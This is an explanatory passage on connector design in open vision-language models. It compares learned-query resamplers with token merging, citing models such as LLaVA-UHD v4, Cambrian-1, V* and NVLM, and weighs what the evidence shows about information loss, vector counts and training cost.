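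Three of the LLaVA-UHD v4 authors also worked on MiniCPM-V, whose version 2.6 uses a resampler. They chose merging for the new model because merging had the higher average in every setting they tested.

Learned queries are still in use. Fang and colleagues, writing in May 2026, describe resamplers as one of the two dominant types of connector, and a robot policy from the same year uses one. Some designs add spatial structure to the queries. Zhu and colleagues describe Cambrian-1, in which learned queries attend only to their own region of the image, and ParGo, which has separate queries for local and global information. They also describe V\*, a model that searches an image for the objects a question mentions. When there are one or two such objects, it passes them through a linear layer and the whole image through a resampler. When there are more, it uses the resampler for everything. V\*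 evidently uses the resampler to save space where detail matters less.

These lists cover only open models. Dai and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of the leading proprietary models had not disclosed their architectures.

The decision to drop a resampler is weak evidence that resamplers lose information, because models without one usually still compress the image and often give the language model a different number of vectors. NVLM still reduces each section of an image from 1,024 vectors to 256, four times as many as Flamingo's resampler provides for an entire image. If text recognition improves after such a switch, the larger number of vectors could be the reason.

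New models also tend to change more than the resampler. The Flamingo-style IDEFICS-80B has a reputation for lagging well behind the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-13B on visual questions. Dai and colleagues caution that such comparisons also involve different language models, vision encoders and, most importantly, training data.

Training time also affects the choice of connector. At 448 pixels, Lin and colleagues needed 6.5 hours for the first stage of training with all 1,024 vectors, but only 1.3 hours with a convolutional connector that kept 144. A developer with a fixed training budget will pick the connector that gives the best model within it, even if a resampler could transmit every detail after ten times as much training.
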